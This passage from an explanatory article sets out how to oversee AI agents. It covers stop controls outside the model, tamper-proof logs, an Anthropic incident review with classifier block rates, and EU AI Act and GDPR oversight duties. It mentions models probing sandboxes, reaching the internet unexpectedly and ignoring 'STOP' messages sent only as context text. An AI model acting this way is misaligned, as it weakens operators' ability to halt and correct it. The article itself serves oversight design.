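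An agent therefore needs a way to declare a task impossible, and developers should test it by giving the agent an impossible task. The manager needs a separate stop control that works without the model's cooperation. Summer Yue's "STOP" messages reached her agent only as more text in the context. A stop button for the invoice agent should do four things outside the model:

1. refuse every new tool call, including any still waiting from the current step
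2. end running commands and sub-agents
3. cancel the agent's credentials
4. list the actions that finished and those whose outcome is unknown

If the manager presses the button during a transfer, the harness shouldn't retry the transfer or mark it as failed until the bank confirms what happened.

Software can also stop a run. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt test and training runs when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also estimated that, in the three other incidents, auto mode's classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because the classifier had been instructed not to block hacking exercises.

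### Logs that somebody reads

The records of the January run existed for months before anyone understood them. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts in July, didn't include that run. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for outside investigators. A wider search then covered 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for a model to review, and the search found no other cases as serious.

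A useful log records each tool call and its result, who or what approved it, and which instruction was in force. The harness should store the log where the agent can't edit it. If an action is irreversible, someone should read the log soon enough to respond. For example, a bank may be able to recall a transfer after an hour, but probably not after seven months.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

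- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so automatic checks can do much of the routine work. But a classifier alone can't satisfy the article, because the duty concerns what people are able to do. Other articles require automatic logs, and require organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

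These duties cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring for individuals and access to public benefits. They would apply to an agent that screened job applicants, but probably not to the invoice agent, because paying company suppliers isn't on the list.

The duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

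Article 22 of the EU's data protection law already applies, whatever the AI Act's timetable. It generally allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person only in limited cases. In most of those cases, the person can demand that a human review the decision. An agent that rejected loan applications by itself would therefore need a human reviewer today.
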